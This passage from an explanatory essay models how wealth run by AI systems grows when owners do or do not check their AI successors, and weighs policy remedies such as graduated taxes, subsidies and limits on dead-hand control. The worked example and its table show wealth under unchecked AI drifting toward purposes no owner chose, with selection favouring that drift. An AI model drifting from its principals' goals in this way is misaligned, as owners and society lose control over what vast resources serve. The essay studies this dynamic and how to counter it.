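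Suppose two groups of owners begin with equal wealth and the same goal. One group checks every successor and grows by 10 percent a year. The other doesn't check and grows by 12 percent, but each year 3 percent of the wealth still serving the original goal drifts to other purposes.

| Use of the wealth after 50 years | Multiple of one group's starting wealth | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal, owners who check | 117 | 29% |
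| Original goal, owners who don't check | 63 | 16% |
| Other purposes | 226 | 56% |

Checking serves the goal better, leaving 117 units for it instead of 63. But the checkers' share of all wealth falls from half to 29 percent, and most resources end up serving purposes that nobody had at the start. Selection works against the checkers, while goal drift among the other owners enters the transmission term. Obedient AI should reduce the resources needed for checking. If checking required none, both groups would grow equally fast, and only the owners who didn't check would lose their goal.

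Caution is likely to disadvantage owners most when opportunities are new. An owner who hurries into an unfamiliar industry with an unfamiliar kind of AI may claim most of the industry while a careful rival is still testing. In a settled market, owners gain less by rushing.

Preserving an owner's instructions perfectly also has dangers. An instruction to support the town's weavers becomes useless once the town has none, and an owner may regret what she told her AI at 30. While she is alive she can change her instructions, and an obedient AI will follow the new ones, but after her death there may be nobody with the authority to change them.

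### Changing the link between goals and growth

Only some taxes would change the covariance. If the government took 1 percent of both Upton's and Vance's wealth each year, their shares after 50 years would still be 17 and 83 percent, because both fortunes would grow more slowly by the same factor. To hold their shares steady, it would have to tax Vance's wealth each year at a rate about 3 percentage points higher than Upton's. A tax whose rate rose with wealth could do this once Vance was far enough ahead.

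Subsidies can reduce what an owner must spend on her goal. If the government paid three fifths of Upton's hospital bills, she could provide the same care with 2 percent of her wealth instead of 5. She would then reinvest 98 percent, as Vance does, so caring for patients would no longer make her wealth grow more slowly than Vance's.

A legal minimum can protect owners who have a scruple by holding their competitors to the same standard. If every firm must have a person approve dismissals, an owner who would have insisted on it anyway is not at a disadvantage. She still would be if she wanted more review than the law requires, or if her competitors were in a country without the law. A charge on harm to others, like the proposed tax on automated jobs, would also protect owners who already avoid causing that harm.

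Owners can also agree to make growth matter less. Upton and Vance could put their fortunes into a joint fund, with half of all future spending reserved for each. The fund could reinvest as much as Vance does now, and neither could gain control at the other's expense. Owners with equal fortunes might accept this as insurance against falling behind. But by year 50, Vance would have little reason to sign, and an earlier agreement would need a court strong enough to enforce it against him.

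Limits on how long the dead can control property would work through the transmission term instead. English law has long had such a limit, the rule against perpetuities. If courts required trustees to reconsider a founder's instructions every 25 years, this would restore some of the turnover that obedient AI removes.

The owners who gain most from growth also have the most money to spend on changing these rules. Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic power can shape policy in ways that then add to that power. If Vance spent part of his fortune on a successful campaign against the tax, his share would start to rise again.
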